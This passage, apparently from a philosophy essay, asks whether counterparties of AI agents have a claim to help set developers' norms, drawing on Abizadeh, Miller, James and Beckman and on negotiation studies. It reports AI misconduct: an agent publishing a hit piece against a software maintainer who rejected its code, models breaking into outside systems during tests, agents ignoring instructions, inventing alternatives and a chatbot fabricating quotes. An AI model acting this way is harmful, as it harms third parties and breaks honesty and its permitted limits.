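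The instructions were probably also milder than those in the competition. One participant wanted Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", which is far from ordering it to lie, and another worried about looking like a haggler in front of colleagues. Both results could be true if instructions matter a lot at the extremes but not much in the range that people choose when dealing with colleagues. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find an effect of people's prompting strategies.

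### Different models with the same instructions

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the instructions for buyers' agents differed only in the budget, and those for sellers' agents differed only in the product details. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller's agent had the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from a weaker model, the buyer got 11% to 17% off, and the seller took in 7% to 14% less than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, the buyer paid only 1% to 2% more.

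Those percentages come from the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Their average price was over $1.4 million, so houses must dominate the average, and the percentages may be a poor guide to used-car deals. By comparison, $150 is under 2% of the price of a $9,000 car.

In the same study, a written norm did not always determine how agents behaved. Buyers' agents had instructions not to reveal their budget unless they had to, but many revealed it anyway, often early in the conversation when the seller's agent asked. The seller's agent then made offers near that figure, and some buyers' agents accepted prices above retail. That norm was meant to protect the buyer, but an agent could likewise ignore a norm that protects its counterparty.

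Anthropic assigned models at random, so its evidence on the effect of the model is stronger than its evidence on instructions. In two of its four markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

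The participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred what Haiku had got them. A developer that relies on complaints to identify the people its norms affect is therefore likely to miss some of them, since people who don't notice losing $27 on a bike are unlikely to complain about the norm involved.

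In the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, the harm to counterparties came from an unintended bias towards the first offer that customers' agents received. The agents had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, but all the models favoured the first offer so strongly that a fast reply was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A restaurant with the right menu and a lower price could lose the sale by answering second, although no agent had lied to it or broken a rule.

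The habit resembles how the model treated irregular incomes in the tenant's case. Bansal and colleagues also added fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about rivals to some sellers' advertising. Adding these comes closer to varying a norm, since a rule could forbid fake awards, but they designed the test to see how easily such tactics would sway the buyers' agents.

None of these studies varied a developer's trained norms while keeping everything else the same. The competition varied only the instructions that a principal or deployer writes. Isolating the developer's part would require training two versions of one model, one that will bluff and one that won't, and having both bargain with people. A developer could do this easily, and outside researchers could try it with an open-weight model. The models in these studies are also old by now, and newer ones may be harder to trick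 and better at bluffing.

### People who never chose to deal with an agent

Everyone in the experiments had agreed to bargain or had an agent that existed to do so, but neither was true of Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, widely used free software for drawing charts, so his position is much like that of the invented maintainer. According to the programmer Willison (2026), an account that was evidently an AI agent submitted a small change in February 2026 that was meant to make the software faster. Shambaugh turned it down. The project had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

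The agent answered with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, it had gone through his past contributions to the project and used them to build a story of hypocrisy and selfishness. The invented maintainer could at least delete an unwanted email and hear no more about it, whereas Shambaugh's refusal set off the attack.

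It is hard to say which norm failed. The project's rule bound contributors but not the agent. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they were running a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A developer's norm that relies on spotting a pattern over several days would not work against such switching. But the switching doesn't explain the post, since whichever model wrote it presumably had its target's name in its context.

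It is also unclear whether the agent acted on its own. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), which passed on Shambaugh's summary of the affair, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. If the operator asked for the attack, the model's norms permitted it to obey. If not, they failed to stop it from attacking someone unprompted. Shambaugh was equally exposed in either case, but the answer affects how to divide the blame between the operator and a developer.

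Shambaugh could do very little in response beyond rejecting the code, which he had already done, and publishing his side of the story. For days he had nobody to complain to, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

Shambaugh had more success with a news site than with the agent, because Ars Technica had a name and a reputation to protect, while the agent's operator stayed anonymous. The site ran an article about the affair with quotations that he had never said or written. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the journalists had used a chatbot, and that it made up the quotations because his blog blocks AI tools. He asked for a correction, and the site admitted that the quotations were AI fabrications.

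Outsiders can do even less when they don't know an agent is involved. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

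A norm against breaking into computers could not fully apply here, because the task was to break in. The isolation of the test environment was meant to protect outsiders, and it failed. The three organisations hardly count as counterparties, because the models were not trying to deal with them. They could secure their systems as they would against any intruder, but they had no chance to refuse to take part. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only a developer can carry out such a review, so outsiders depend on its willingness to look and to report what it finds.

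### From an effect to a claim

If a better experiment found that letting agents bluff costs human sellers 10% of the price, it would show that sellers have a stake in the norm and how large that stake is, but not that they are entitled to help set the norm. The results on models suggest that the size of an effect isn't enough to create that entitlement. People represented by Haiku lost a couple of dollars when bargaining against Opus over an item with a median price of $12, yet hardly anyone would say that a seller may help choose the buyer's model. Paying for a better agent is like hiring a better lawyer, which can also cost the other side a great deal without giving them a say in the choice.

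A defender of the all-affected principle can treat choosing a lawyer as a private matter, like choosing a husband. That may well be right, but we couldn't establish it by measuring prices.

The size of an effect also depends on the norm used as the baseline. The warmest agents in the competition left the other side about $12 better off per table than the coldest did, and that money came from the warm agents' own principals. A seller who meets a cold agent ends up about $12 worse off than one who meets a warm agent, but may have had no right to that money. Under Valentini's earlier definition, the seller has a stake in the choice either way. Whether that stake is in fair treatment or in a stranger's generosity depends on what buyers owe sellers, which the experiments did not address.

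The harm to Shambaugh is clear without a regression analysis. It most obviously supports a right to have the post taken down and to know who was responsible for it. He may also have a claim to a say in how agents treat maintainers who turn them away, but the harm alone doesn't establish that claim, just as being libelled by a newspaper doesn't give a person a say in its editorial rules.

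## Subjection understood as coercion

Under the all-subjected principle, a claim to a say depends on how a rule treats a person, so even a large loss is not enough to create one. The most influential version of the principle equates subjection with coercion. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, used it to argue that foreigners have a right to take part in making a state's border laws. (A different version looks at claimed authority, which a body can have without coercing anyone.)

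### From coercion to a right to take part

Abizadeh begins with personal autonomy, as the philosopher Joseph Raz described it. Autonomous people have the mental capacity to make and pursue plans, and an adequate range of valuable options. They are also independent, meaning nobody subjects them to an outside will by coercion or manipulation. Abizadeh argues that coercion invades a person's independence however many options remain, even if a threat removes only one.

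In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), a reply to the political theorist David Miller, Abizadeh restated the argument in numbered propositions. Its core is:

1. A state's laws subject people to coercion, because they credibly authorise force and threaten punishment.
2. That coercion presumptively invades people's autonomy.
3. People subject to a state's laws therefore have a right to take part, as free and equal persons, in the political process that makes them.

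Border laws threaten foreigners with prison and authorise guards to use force on them, so foreigners should have a part in making those laws. Abizadeh thinks that anyone who accepts the third proposition, even for reasons unrelated to autonomy, has to accept this conclusion. The word "presumptively" is a small concession, since it leaves open whether a law still invades the independence of people who have had their part in justifying it democratically.

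Abizadeh contrasts actual participation with a liberal standard of hypothetical justification. A law meets this standard if its makers could justify it to everyone as free and equal persons. An enlightened autocrat or a considerate developer could meet it.

According to Abizadeh, who takes two of his examples from Canada's Criminal Code, states coerce people in three ways:

- Officials use direct force, for instance when they drag someone away or lock them up.
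- Laws authorise force. Section 25 lets officers use as much force as they need to enforce the law. People are subject to it even if no officer ever touches them, because officers stand ready to act.
- Laws threaten punishment. Section 235 sets a life sentence for murder.

A threat has no effect on someone who never hears of it, but an authorisation to use force can coerce someone who doesn't know about it. Abizadeh points out that a secret order allowing officials to use force on someone coerces that person as much as a published law would.

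On this account, people can be subject to coercion that never changes what they do. American border law coerces foreigners whom guards turn back and those who stay away for fear of arrest. Abizadeh holds that people who cross illegally are also subject to its coercion, as are people, perhaps in Zambia, who never thought of going.

### Miller's objection

Miller replied to the 2008 article in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He accepts that border controls restrict freedom but denies that they entitle foreigners to a democratic say, because he separates coercion from prevention. Nguyen (2014), in *The Debate of Immigration*, recounts Miller's example of coercion, in which a mugger forces one specific act on a victim by threatening to stab her unless she hands over her cash. Prevention only rules something out. Miller thinks it leaves autonomy intact as long as enough other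 options remain, and so needs some justification but not a democratic one.

In another of Miller's examples, Peter wants to have dinner with Jane at a Thai restaurant. She says she won't go there but will go anywhere else. Her threat rules out the evening he had in mind, but it would be silly to say she had coerced him.

Abizadeh agrees that Jane does not coerce Peter in the original example, but objects that her threat involves neither force nor a shortage of options, so it cannot settle a dispute about threats that involve force. He changes the example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant. Peter can still eat anywhere else, so on Miller's account Jane has not coerced him, which is very hard to believe.

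In a similar example, an enlightened master gives a happy servant an adequate range of options. She has no wish to leave, but he would beat her if she tried. Abizadeh thinks the master invades her independence because he threatens to use her body for purposes that are not her own.

Miller imagines a Scottish landowner who threatens that anyone who sets foot on a remote island will be shot. Hardly anyone wants to go there, and Miller calls the coercion merely hypothetical for people who would never consider doing what is forbidden. Abizadeh replies that he is no more likely to commit murder than to land on the island, yet the law against murder coerces him. If people's independence depended on what they want, they could become more independent by giving up their desires.

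A wider difficulty for Miller is that, by his reasoning, citizens would have no democratic claim to help make the law against murder, because it forbids one thing and leaves everything else open. The same would apply to most of the criminal law. Abizadeh also quotes an earlier book in which Miller criticised the economist Friedrich Hayek for a similar argument. Miller wrote there that someone who obeys a threat escapes the punishment, but the threat has still changed what they do.

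Abizadeh's argument is stronger than Miller's where force is concerned. Miglino (2021) replies similarly to a later version of Miller's argument, saying that having many options is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. For AI agents, though, the agreement between Abizadeh and Miller may matter more. Both think that a preventive threat invades autonomy, and calls for democratic justification, if it leaves a person without an adequate range of options. A counterparty whom nobody has threatened with force could still appeal to the need for adequate options.

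### Ultimatums and missing alternatives

Abizadeh's 2008 article sets four conditions for a coercive threat. The threatener tells the target that it will bring about some outcome if the target takes a certain action. The target sees that outcome as a reason not to take that action, and the threatener makes the threat because it expects this. The target must also believe that the threatener is able and willing to carry out the threat.

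Those four conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Abizadeh adds that a threat meeting all four is coercive if the threatened outcome involves physical force against the person. In a note, he says he would also defend counting such a threat as coercive without physical force if the outcome would deprive the person of an otherwise adequate range of options, or of an option fundamental to their projects or life plan.

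Almost any firm offer meets the first four conditions. Suppose a buyer's agent tells the car seller, "Accept by five or I buy elsewhere." The agent means to give the seller a reason not to hold out, and the seller believes the ultimatum. But like Jane's refusal to eat Thai food, the ultimatum involves no threat of force, and a seller who refuses keeps the car and can offer it to other buyers.

The ultimatum may still be a threat in the ordinary sense. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) classifies a message between AI bargainers as a threat if it uses a fallback as leverage, but not if it merely mentions one. The ultimatum is a threat by that rule, which shows that calling a message a threat does little to settle whether it is coercive.

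When an AI agent tells a seller that it will buy another car instead, that car may not exist. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all, invented alternatives to the deal they were negotiating. The lie doesn't affect whether the ultimatum is coercive, because the seller has the same options either way. A mugger with a toy gun still coerces a victim who thinks it is real.

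Lying to the seller is closer to manipulation than to coercion, and Raz counts manipulation as an invasion of independence too. Abizadeh limits his argument to coercion for methodological reasons, and says that other forms of political power, such as ideological manipulation, may also need justifying. A parallel argument from manipulation would suit a norm on bluffing much better than the argument from coercion does, but its defender would have to explain why a lie about a second-hand car is an exercise of political power.

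The shopper with the washing machine is in the same position as the car seller, as long as other shops sell washing machines. The maintainer can delete the email. Scott Shambaugh's experience suggests how that could change. An agent publicly attacked him after he rejected its code. Nobody had threatened him beforehand, so the attack doesn't fit the definition of a coercive threat. But if maintainers came to expect such attacks, a norm that permitted the attacks would put pressure on maintainers whenever they considered refusing an agent. Whether that pressure was coercive would depend on how badly an attack could damage a maintainer's working life.

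The tenant comes closest to meeting the test of inadequate options. Suppose a landlord's agent writes that it will close the application unless the tenant sends two years of accounts, which the tenant doesn't have. The tenant can try another landlord if only one asks for this, but if every large landlord does, the tenant may have to choose between a stranger's spare room and leaving the city. For someone whose job is there, leaving could also remove an option fundamental to their life plan.

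A landlord might object that it controls only its own flats. But the other landlords' flats are also closed to this tenant, so its refusal leaves the tenant with too little, when its acceptance would have been enough. Awkwardly, this means a landlord can become a coercer because its rivals bought the same software.

The developer has threatened nobody, even though the landlords all use its model. Abizadeh's definition of coercion requires an intention to give someone a reason to act. If the model's bias against irregular incomes is an accident of training, nobody at the company had that intention toward the tenants. Perhaps a developer that knows about the bias and leaves it in place has adopted it as a norm. Counting this as coercion would extend the definition, since tolerating a side effect is not the same as making a threat.

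### Blocked accounts and reports to the authorities

Abizadeh defines physical force as acting on a person's body or restricting the space in which the body can move. Most AI agents can do neither, although one that ran a building's door locks could restrict where people move. Agents can more easily block an account or report someone to the authorities.

Blocking an account is an act, so it can be coercive without meeting the conditions for a threat. Abizadeh requires a coercive act to be intentional and to have the normal effect of removing, in advance, an option the person would otherwise have had. Physical force is then sufficient but not necessary, and he allows that other ways of stopping people in advance may count.

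A marketplace's agent that suspends a car dealer's account meets the requirement, but so does a customer who buys the last washing machine in a shop, and nobody would call that coercion. Abizadeh offers no further test for acts without force, but his tests for threats seem a natural source of one. If they apply here, a private seller who has four other sites is not coerced by losing an account on one of them, but a dealer who finds nearly every customer through a single site may well be coerced by losing an account there.

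Traders may never read a norm that lets an agent suspend accounts, so it also resembles a law authorising force more than one threatening punishment. If Abizadeh is right about secret orders, traders could be subject to the norm without knowing it exists.

Reporting someone is different because the state, not the agent, then applies any force. In Miller's example, an obnoxious neighbour keeps trying to enter his house until the police remove him. Miller thinks he owes the neighbour no democratic justification. Abizadeh agrees that a householder need not democratically justify each call to the police, but says that the neighbour was entitled to a part in making the law of trespass. Similarly, an agent that reports a suspected fraud relies on a law that the suspect may have had a part in making, but the suspect had no part in making the norm for how much suspicion is enough to report.

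Using a report as leverage is worse. Suppose a buyer's agent offers $6,000 for the car and adds that it will tell the tax office about the seller's undeclared income if the seller refuses. This meets the four conditions for a threat, and the seller might end up in prison. Abizadeh's test requires the threatened outcome to involve force against the person, and it is unclear whether force that a third party might use later is enough. The threat still seems much closer to Jane's threat to lock Peter up than to her refusal to join him for dinner.

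### Users who can switch to another AI

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider coercion by AI systems directly, though they write about users. They ask whether experts or the people an AI affects should decide its norms. Reasonable people disagree deeply about morality, so nobody can show that a set of norms is correct. A democratic process might supply a political justification where the theoretical one is missing.

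Steingrüber and Baum conclude that an argument from coercion supports the democratic option only if its defenders can establish four propositions:

1. It is possible to coerce people through an AI's norms.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Leaving the norms to experts could not prevent the illegitimate coercion.

On the first proposition, they imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user because of its norms. If this is coercion, the coercer is whoever set the norms, and the assistant is only the means. The coercion is therefore indirect, but they think it is still real. An abusive partner who limits what someone can do with their bank account also coerces them indirectly.

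Whether the meat-eater is coerced depends on how easily they can go elsewhere. Someone who can use another assistant, or walk to the butcher, is no more coerced than a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. Steingrüber and Baum take the same view of a bowling club with a dress code, as long as members can bowl elsewhere. If everyone had to shop through that one assistant, and avoiding it was very hard, the refusal would be coercive.

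This makes exit more important than it is for Abizadeh, who thinks that a threat of force coerces people whatever their alternatives. The two positions are compatible, because the meat-buying assistant doesn't threaten anyone with force, and without such a threat Abizadeh's argument also depends largely on the options that remain.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with the other propositions. The second assumes that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it. This is itself a moral claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the argument, though they suggest that we may be surer about coercion than about most things. The third faces a regress, because any vote or discussion has rules, such as equality among the participants, that some affected people might reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on so little that someone has to add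 further norms without their agreement.

Against the fourth, experts might justify their choices with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. One such rule is to score each action under each moral theory, weight the scores by how plausible the theories are, and pick the action with the highest total. Experts could instead prevent the coercion by making sure that several differently aligned AIs are available for every purpose, so that users could leave any AI whose norms they disliked. Steingrüber and Baum recommend safeguards against AI monopolies and overly uniform alignment, along with a mixture of expert judgement and public participation.

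### Counterparties who cannot choose the other side's agent

Extending this argument from users to counterparties is an inference, and the remedy is harder to extend. A user who dislikes one AI can switch to another, but the car seller cannot choose the buyer's AI, and the buyer has little reason to pick the agent that treats sellers best. *When Agents Act Unwatched* observes that the person who gives an agent permission and the person who needs a remedy are often different people. A principal's agreement to an agent's norms therefore doesn't settle whether those norms are acceptable to anyone else.

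Counterparties can sometimes leave the deal instead, which is usually enough to protect the car seller. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the market can impose order only where people can choose whom they deal with. The market cannot protect a pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle, because the pedestrian never chose to deal with the AI.

Variety among AIs can still help counterparties indirectly. Suppose, hypothetically, that any one model has a 30% chance of treating a particular tenant's income as a problem. If every landlord uses the same model, the tenant has a 30% chance of facing that problem with every landlord. If the landlords are split among three models whose faults are independent, the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Real models' faults would probably overlap, so the true chance would lie between the two.

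But the landlords choose the models, and they might all prefer a strict one, much as entrants in the bargaining competition tended to give their agents harsher instructions for the second round. Three developers competing for landlords' business could end up offering equally strict models. The number of AIs on sale matters less to counterparties than whether the people they deal with use agents with different norms.

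Counterparties who want to leave also need to know whom they are dealing with. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents disclose their principals and their purpose, which would help. It also proposes that people should ordinarily be entitled to use online services through agents, and that platforms should have to justify any restriction by pointing to actual or reasonably expected harm. That would protect users from being shut out, but it would limit a platform's own ability to exit by making it harder to refuse to deal with their agents. A large company in that position would still be much less vulnerable than the tenant.

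People who already rent can exit less easily than applicants, because they would have to break a lease and move house. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) reports on landlords who deal with tenants through chatbots, and on a renter who just wants help from a human. *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo* (Russo, 2026) reports that the company has launched an agent for everything from leasing enquiries to repairs. If such an agent were the only way to get a broken boiler fixed, its norms would bind the tenant more tightly than any norm for buying cars binds a seller. They would bind the tenant much less if the tenant could phone a person instead.

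### Involuntary and indefinite subjection

Even a tenant with no exit might not be entitled to a democratic say. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, James agrees with Abizadeh, against Miller, about what coercion is, but thinks Abizadeh exaggerates how many people it reaches. James gives the example of cycling past a maximum-security prison. The prison coerces its inmates and searches its visitors, but it does not coerce a passing cyclist, even one who might visit some day. On James's view, American border law likewise coerces a Zambian only once that person takes steps to enter the United States.

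Abizadeh's 2008 article anticipates part of this. He argues that a Nigerian law against gay sex in Nigeria does not threaten an American at home, because most laws are not addressed to outsiders, but that border laws are different because they forbid every outsider to enter without permission. James would reply that a threat also has to be credible, and that a state cannot enforce its border against someone who stays thousands of miles away.

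An agent's norms are less confined than a prison's, because a prison stays in one place while an agent can email a maintainer who has not approached it. James's limit therefore excludes fewer people from the reach of a developer's norms than from the reach of border laws, though receiving an email is still not coercion.

James's second objection is that coercion requires democratic legitimation only if people are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. Taking part in democratic decisions is a continuing way of legitimating power, so it suits people who remain under that power. Others are owed something less:

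- Visitors from rich democracies choose to come and soon leave, so their express consent is enough. James doubts that Côte d'Ivoire owes a vote to French people looking for cheap beach houses.
- Refugees have no real choice about facing a border. While they are subject to the state only temporarily, it owes them a strong hypothetical justification that treats them as free and equal.
- Immigrants and long-term refugees should be able to take part, because they put down roots and may find it hard to leave.

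Among people who deal with AI agents, the car seller and the shopper resemble the visitors. The person looking for a flat is more like a refugee, since everyone needs somewhere to live but the search eventually ends. On James's view, the landlords would owe that person good reasons for their demands, but not a say in setting them. An existing tenant who can reach the landlord only through the landlord's AI agent seems more like the immigrant.

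The comparison depends on what has to last indefinitely. A search for a flat may take six weeks, but the norm about irregular incomes will also apply to the tenant's later searches for as long as the landlords keep the model. A freelancer who rents in the same city for twenty years is subject to it only now and then, but cannot expect to be free of it. Counting each search separately makes the subjection look temporary, just as looking at one fault report makes the burden on a maintainer look trivial.

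James also questions whether freedom from coercion is the right starting point. Following the philosopher Allen Buchanan, James holds that people have no right against being coerced to do what justice already requires of them. On this view, a marketplace's agent that freezes a swindler's account would wrong nobody, even if the swindler had no part in making the norm. The argument applies less easily to the tenant, because justice does not obviously require anyone to have a regular income.

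## Subjection understood as being under claimed authority

A tax office that tells a freelancer to file a return by 31 January can fine her if she doesn't. On Abizadeh's account, the threat of punishment makes her subject to the office. Beckman thinks she is subject to it because it claims that she ought to file, which it could do even if it had no power to fine anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes being justified in coercing people from having the power to impose duties on them.

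Beckman's theory covers clubs and companies as well as states, so it is easier to apply to a company's norms than most of the literature is. Beckman does not discuss AI agents, so applying the theory to them is an inference.

### Orders, advice and invitations

Beckman uses examples to show that a binding decision gives people more than an incentive. If terrorists announce that they will set off a bomb unless the government meets their demands, their decision gives officials a good reason to clear buildings, but only because of what might happen otherwise. When a stamp club decides to meet only on Tuesdays, by contrast, it claims that its members ought to follow the decision because the club has made it. If local thugs had forced the chairman to hold the meetings on Tuesdays, the club would have decided nothing, even though keen members would have had the same practical reason to turn up.

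An invitation doesn't bind anyone either. Someone with excellent reasons to accept it still does nothing wrong by staying at home. Beckman finds the same contrast in the workplace. A colleague who advises a lecturer to give a talk next week offers a suggestion to weigh up, whereas an employer who decides that the lecturer should give the talk claims the right to settle the question.

Two ideas from legal philosophy describe what the employer claims. Joseph Raz called a reason exclusionary if it is a reason not to act on other reasons. The lecturer may be tired and behind with marking, but the employer intends the decision to rule those considerations out, not merely to outweigh them. H. L. A. Hart's idea is that an authority's decisions bind people whatever those decisions require. If the employer had chosen a seminar, the lecturer would have had to give a seminar, for the same reason. A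 promise has only the exclusionary feature, since someone who has promised a talk owes only that talk.

### The conditions for de facto authority

Beckman rejects the view that people are subject only to bodies that really have the right to direct them. He argues that an unjust decision binds nobody morally, so on this view the people it wronged would have no claim to take part when they most needed one. He also cites the philosopher Robert Wolff, who thought it possible that all claims to authority are wrong. If they are, this view would never give anyone a claim to take part in anything.

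Beckman relies instead on what Raz called de facto authority. A de facto authority claims the right to make binding decisions, and at least some people believe it has that right. Raz counted either condition as enough, but Beckman requires both. In one of his examples, a stranger asks a shopkeeper why the shop is closed on Sundays. The shopkeeper mistakes the stranger for an official and agrees to open. The stranger gave no order and so did not exercise authority, despite the shopkeeper's belief. An employer whose authority no employee accepts is not a de facto authority either, because an authority must have some success in directing people.

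Rules must also give the authority its power to decide. A chess club's bylaws do this for its president, and the Catholic Church's rules do it for the pope. The rules can be informal, such as an agreement among friends to settle certain questions together. This requirement seems to exclude ordinary swindlers. An AI agent that pretends to represent the tax office claims authority, and its victims believe it, but no rule has given it any power to collect tax.

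The subjects of a de facto authority are all the people whose conduct it claims to regulate, whether or not they accept its claim. Beckman argues that nobody can disobey a decision that doesn't claim to bind them, so people who disobey an authority must already be its subjects. People can also be subjects without being formal members. In some housing associations, for example, only owners can be members, although the rules cover every resident. Beckman thinks the tenants in such a building should take part in making the rules if the association is to be democratic.

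The claim to take part is a strong presumption, but it applies only if the association ought to be democratic, and Beckman's principle does not settle which associations ought to be. Poscharsky (2024), in a review of the book, objects that Beckman gives no criteria for, or even examples of, collective decisions that need not be democratic. The omission matters for companies, since many people think a company may run its business without a vote.

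Beckman also thinks an association should presumptively exclude anyone who is not subject to its decisions, because each vote counts for less when more people vote. He adds that excluding people does not make it legitimate to ignore their interests. If counterparties are not subjects, his theory gives a company some reason to keep them out of its decisions even if it would be willing to let them in.

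### The argument from the addressee

The addressee of a rule is the one whose conduct it directs, as distinct from the people it affects. The addressee of a conduct norm is the agent. A norm against revealing a buyer's price limit requires nothing of the car seller, who may ask for the limit, try to guess it or give up without breaking any rule.

The agent's messages to the seller are not orders either. An offer of $7,000 is a kind of invitation, and a seller who refuses it disobeys nobody. If the agent adds that similar cars sell for $7,600, that may give the seller a reason to believe something, but Beckman denies that experts who tell people what to believe claim authority over what they do.

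If subjection requires a claim to obedience, neither the norm nor the message makes the seller a subject. Beckman also holds that a decision is private if it claims no authority over others, however much it affects them. This is how he explains why Nozick's suitors have no say in whom the woman marries. By the same reasoning, a developer's choice of bargaining norms would be private in relation to sellers.

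The argument applies even where the stakes are high. A landlord's agent may tell an applicant, "You must send two years of accounts," but the applicant has to send them only if they want that flat. Beckman makes a similar point about recipes, which can be authoritative on how to make muffins but not on whether anyone should make them. An applicant turned away by every large landlord has lost a great deal but has not disobeyed anyone. A maintainer who feels obliged to fix a fault after reading that it "must be fixed by Friday" is in much the same position as the shopkeeper, because the company presumably claims no right to the maintainer's time.

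A legal philosopher might doubt that conduct norms are orders to anyone. *The Nature of Authority* presents a general theory in which authoritative directives come from personal, rationally competent beings and govern the behaviour of such beings. If software is not a personal being, training a model to keep a price limit secret is more like setting a thermostat than giving an order. The people a developer directs are its staff and the customers who must follow its usage policies. If the developer ought to be democratic, Beckman's principle would give these people a say and presumptively exclude counterparties. That electorate would probably favour principals over strangers, as a poll of users would.

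Automation could shrink that electorate further. A dealership that forbids its salespeople to mention a rival's prices claims authority over them, so they would have a claim to a say in the rule if the dealership ought to be democratic. If AI agents replace the salespeople and the rule stays, no person on the sales floor is subject to it. Customers are as well informed as before, but the employees who might have objected to the rule are gone.

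The point about private decisions adds little to the argument. Poscharsky notes that Beckman separates the question of whether a decision should be democratic from the question of whom to include. Yet Beckman uses claimed authority, his test for whom to include, to decide which matters are private. Calling a developer's norm private therefore only repeats that the developer claims no authority over counterparties, and gives no further reason to exclude them. Most of the argument depends on whether agents actually confine themselves to offers, requests and information.

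### Agents that enforce house rules

Some agents also enforce rules. A marketplace might require traders to ship goods within three days and have an agent warn or suspend those who are late. A trader who ships on the fifth day has broken a rule, unlike a seller who refuses an offer. If some traders believe that the marketplace is entitled to make such rules, it meets Beckman's conditions for de facto authority, and everyone who trades there is subject to that authority.

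Accepting a marketplace's terms does not by itself rule out a trader's claim to help run it. Members of a stamp club also join freely, and they have a claim to run it if it ought to be democratic. Beckman doubts that consent always creates a duty to obey, since it may only give permission, as when a host lets a guest into the house. His theory does not depend on settling this, because it defines subjection by what the association claims. A marketplace that reserves the right to change its rules claims that traders ought to follow any future rules, whatever their content. Hart thought that binding people regardless of content was characteristic of authority.

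The rule about shipping is addressed to traders, while an instruction to suspend anyone with two complaints is addressed to the agent. It would be strange if traders had a claim to a say in the rule but not in the instruction. A sentencing law is addressed to judges, yet burglars are surely subject to it. An instruction that gives an agent power over traders is like a club's bylaws, which set out what its officers may decide. The people under the officers' authority have good reason to want a share in writing those bylaws. The argument from the addressee therefore seems to fail for norms that govern how an agent uses authority over its counterparties.

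A marketplace could have authority over traders who are also subject to the state. Beckman argues that two legal systems cannot both bind a person, because each claims to exclude every competing reason. *Subjection and inclusion* (2023), a review essay on the book, replies that authorities can coexist if they govern different choices, as the state and the International Chess Federation do. A marketplace could likewise govern shipping times while the state governs fraud.

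The same essay doubts that every authority gives its subjects even a presumptive claim to take part. The chess federation regulates fairly trivial choices and is easy to leave, whereas a state regulates basic liberties and is very hard to leave. By that standard, someone who lists one bicycle on a marketplace has no claim to a say in its rules, but a dealer who finds nearly every customer there may have a good one. How hard it is to leave matters here because it affects whether the power is serious enough for its subjects to need a share in it, not because it affects whether anyone is coerced.

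Poscharsky argues that claimed authority can be enough for subjection, even without force. FIFA, football's world governing body, can impose penalties but has no force to back them. If democracy applied only to rule by force, nobody could accuse FIFA of a democratic deficit. The same reasoning applies to a marketplace that can close a trader's account but cannot use physical force against the trader.

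Landlords resemble marketplaces once a lease begins. An agent that tells a tenant to move a bicycle out of the hallway is enforcing a house rule, so the tenant is a subject, like the tenants in Beckman's housing association. An applicant has the strongest claim of the four counterparties as an affected party, but becomes a subject of the landlord only by getting the flat.

### Authority that belongs to the state

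An agent can also pass on orders from the state. Suppose one writes to the freelancer, on behalf of the tax office, that she must send her receipts within 14 days. The order rests on the state's authority, so her claim is to a part in making the state's law. If she is a citizen, she probably has a vote already. Poscharsky points out that a Romanian who lives permanently in Germany cannot vote in state or federal elections there, although German law binds her, and that on Beckman's theory she clearly should be able to. Her claim would be the same whether a person or an agent wrote to her about her taxes.

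The agent might also choose whom to ask for receipts, as well as write the letters. If its model treated irregular incomes as suspicious, freelancers would get more of these orders than people with salaries. The developer that supplied the model claims no more authority over the freelancer than the firm that supplied the envelopes, but the model, unlike the envelopes, would help determine who is audited.

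The freelancer can still have a say in the model's norms through the state, since legislators can require the office to change its instructions or buy a different model. This works only if someone in government finds out how the model chooses. A tenant with a claim to a say in a landlord's house rules would face a similar difficulty if the landlord could neither inspect nor alter the agent it had bought. The agent's developer would have shaped how the landlord used its authority without claiming any authority itself.

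### Contracts and later decisions

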